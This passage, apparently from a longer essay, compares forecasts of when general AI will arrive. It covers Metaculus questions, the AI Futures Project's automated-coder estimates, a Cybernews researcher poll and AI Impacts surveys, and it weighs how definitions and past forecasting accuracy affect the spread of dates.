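Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, comes closest to asking about a cohesive mind. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* recommends one of its questions, which asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system has to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, do well in every subject of a broad exam, and solve programming problems at the level of a job interview. It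 also has to be "unified", which means it should be able to explain its exam answers or describe its progress on the car, for example. This rule is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs joined together to pass the four tests.

A router with four specialists would fail this condition, and a patchwork of agents might too, even if it could do most of the world's office work. In late July 2026, the forecast for this question was October 2032. The forecast for an easier Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which leaves out the model car, was August 2028. The need for a robot accounts for some of the four-year gap, but other conditions differ too.

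The forecasts with the earliest dates concern a much narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, a small group that writes detailed scenarios, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so capable that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

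*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August revision, shows how such a forecast works. Anthropic's staff said that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast at first and four times as fast seven months later. The gain above normal speed rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The update lengthens this doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and it finally uses five months. By November the group had published another revision, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

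In the slowest-component model, the arrival date of general AI depends on the weakest ability. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project follow the strongest one, coding, most closely because they expect it to speed up work on all the others. Progress in a single narrow ability is strong evidence about the date if they are right about that effect and fairly weak evidence if they aren't. The self-reported speedups can't settle whether they are right, because they measure coding and not work on other abilities.

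Some researchers think AGI already exists under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, describes a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. 22% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five. Doing "a wide range" of tasks is far easier than doing "every" task, and 103 people is a small sample.

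In the same poll, 52% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which fits the doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey. Since 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% must have held both views.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | AI that a company would keep over all its software engineers | Mid-2028 |
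| Cybernews poll (October 2026) | Trained-person level on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Within three to five years |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One unified system that passes four tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts (answers from 2024) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts, spring 2026) | Better than a top-tenth professional in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
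| AI Impacts (answers from 2024) | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2098 |

The forecasts in the top and bottom rows are seventy years apart partly because they are for differently defined events. The groups also differ in who took part and when they answered, so definitions can't explain all of the spread. But the two AI Impacts rows come from the same survey, and a change of wording moved the date by 56 years.

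### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about separate abilities have been better than the history of AGI predictions might suggest. In 2016 AI Impacts also asked its 352 respondents when AI would reach a series of smaller milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers in 2023, and the panel had done remarkably well. It had expected AI to write a high-school history essay by about then, when few people outside the field would have believed it. The panel also gave ranges that it was 90% sure of, and the only milestone to fall outside them was beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*, which AI had not yet done.

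A wide range is more likely to contain the outcome. About one in ten well-judged 90% ranges should miss, so a panel that almost never misses may be too cautious. Asterisk's writer also says the 2022 survey kept him from being in awe of the experts.

More recent forecasters have done well over one year. A public survey asked people to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI for 2025. The AI Futures Project reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The error on revenue is awkward for Hanson, who prefers to judge AI by how much the economy pays for it, because progress on that measure was faster than even this enthusiastic group expected.

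They were enthusiastic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says that half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. About three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. (Even here the definition is unstable. Epoch understands "every task" to include robotics, while the AI Futures Project describes the same forecast as covering only cognitive tasks.)

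Forecasters' success in predicting benchmark scores supports their forecast of AGI in 2030 only if people who expect AGI in 2060 would have predicted different scores. But both groups could have extended the same curves by one year and predicted the same scores.

AI Impacts' results show that forecasts of separate milestones are only loosely connected to forecasts of machines that do every task. The 2016 panel was roughly right about many milestones over the next seven years, and it expected machines that do every task around 2061. If only those milestones had mattered, that date should have stayed about the same, but later panels moved it to 2042. Some of the panelists were different, but the later panels had probably also seen something that the list of milestones didn't capture, such as one model achieving many of them at once.

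Forecasters should ask about events on which the two camps disagree. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should also expect that, well before then, some system will learn an unfamiliar office job over three months with no one updating its software. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 probably wouldn't expect that so soon. Checking in 2028 whether any system had done this would be a far better test of the two forecasts than another point gained on a mathematics test.
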